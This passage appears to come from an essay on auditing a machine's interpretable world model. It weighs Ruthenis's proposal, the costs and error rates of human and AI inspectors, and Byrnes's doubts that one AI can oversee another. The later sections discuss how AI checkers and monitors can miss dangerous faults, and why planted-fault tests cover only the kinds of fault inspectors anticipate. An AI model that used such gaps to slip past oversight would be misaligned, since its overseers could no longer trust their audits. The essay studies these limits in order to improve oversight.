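Ruthenis's argument starts with how people understand complicated things. They break an economy into companies and industries, or a body into organs and cells, so that each step is simple enough to hold in mind. He thinks this works because the world has such a structure. If so, the shortest full description of the world would have the same structure, since it would state each shared pattern only once. An inspector could pick any term, trace its definition back to terms they already knew, and then work forward.

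A clear hierarchy would help most with targeted search. If every heading had ten subheadings, five levels would be enough for 100,000 entries. An inspector could find any one by reading at most 50 headings, which would take about eight minutes at ten seconds each. A full audit would still require reading everything. If each of 5 million facts took up one line of code and an inspector could check 200 lines an hour, the audit would take 12.5 person-years.

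A critic of the proposal doubted that people can read even their own world models. Native speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, and scientists often can't explain how they know which problems are promising. Ruthenis agreed that people can't fully explain their intuitions, but argued that they can still retrieve and reason with a vast number of concepts, including everything in science and technology. He thought it would be enough to understand a machine's model that well.

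That may be true for learning new science from the model, but an audit would also have to cover any part that resembles intuition. Inspectors who understood all the explicit knowledge could still miss a dangerous tendency there.

No such model exists yet. Ruthenis considers the theory of how to learn abstractions well developed, but he has not yet formalised how a system would recognise a known pattern in new data. He also has only preliminary ideas for how it would divide raw data into suitable examples. He hopes to solve these problems in three to five years.

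### What cheaper AI changes

AI inspectors could make even very large audits affordable. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by a factor of 13 a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

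If checking one unit cost as much as answering one of those questions, a single pass through the inventories would cost the following:

| What the AI checks | At 30 cents per unit | At 0.04 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 46,000 words and expressions | $13,800 | $18 |
| 5 million facts | $1.5 million | $2,000 |
| 800 million pairs of concepts | $240 million | $320,000 |

At $50 an hour, people would charge about $670 million to check all the pairs for a minute each.

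The cost may not keep falling as fast. Roodman and Bye found that the yearly fall in cost for any given score slowed from a factor of 75 at first to a factor of 4.7 two years later. Gundlach and colleagues report in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that prices for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Even at a factor of 5, the $320,000 cost would drop below $13,000 in two years. The current price of a pass would rarely determine whether a large company audits a model.

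Accuracy is the harder problem. A checker that was right 75 percent of the time would be wrong about 200 million of the 800 million pairs. One that was wrong about only one pair in 1,000 would still make 800,000 mistakes. If most of these were false alarms and a person spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take up to 67 person-years.

Missed faults are worse than false alarms because nobody reviews a unit that has passed. A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each overlook 10 percent of faults would together overlook 1 percent, but two copies of the same model might overlook nearly the same 10 percent.

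People would also have to measure how reliable the checker is. If they reviewed 3,000 of its answers and found no mistakes, its error rate could still be 0.1 percent, which would mean 800,000 wrong answers about pairs. To show with 95 percent confidence that it made no more than one mistake in a million, they would need to review about 3 million answers and find no mistakes. At ten minutes per answer, that would take 250 person-years.

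A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article made a similar point about AI in general. The reader argued that the cost of completing real work includes retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected this "price of trust" to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The reader gave no data, but the calculation above shows how such a slow fall could happen in an audit.

Models can label units cheaply, but the labels that Paulo and colleagues tested were often imprecise. If a unit's label is wrong, even a perfect fact-checker will approve or reject the wrong belief.

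Byrnes doubts that more computing power alone would solve this. He thinks an AI could not follow the thoughts of an equally capable AI in real time, and probably could not even if it ran 1,000 times as fast. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 13 a year, it would take less than three years to fall by a factor of 1,000. He also points out that developers need an AI they can trust before they can use it to control another.

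Inspectors could test an AI checker by planting known faults in a copy of the model and counting how many the checker finds. This would take much less human work than reviewing millions of answers, because the inspectors would already know where the faults were. But they could plant only the kinds of fault they had thought of, so a checker that found every planted fault might still miss other kinds.
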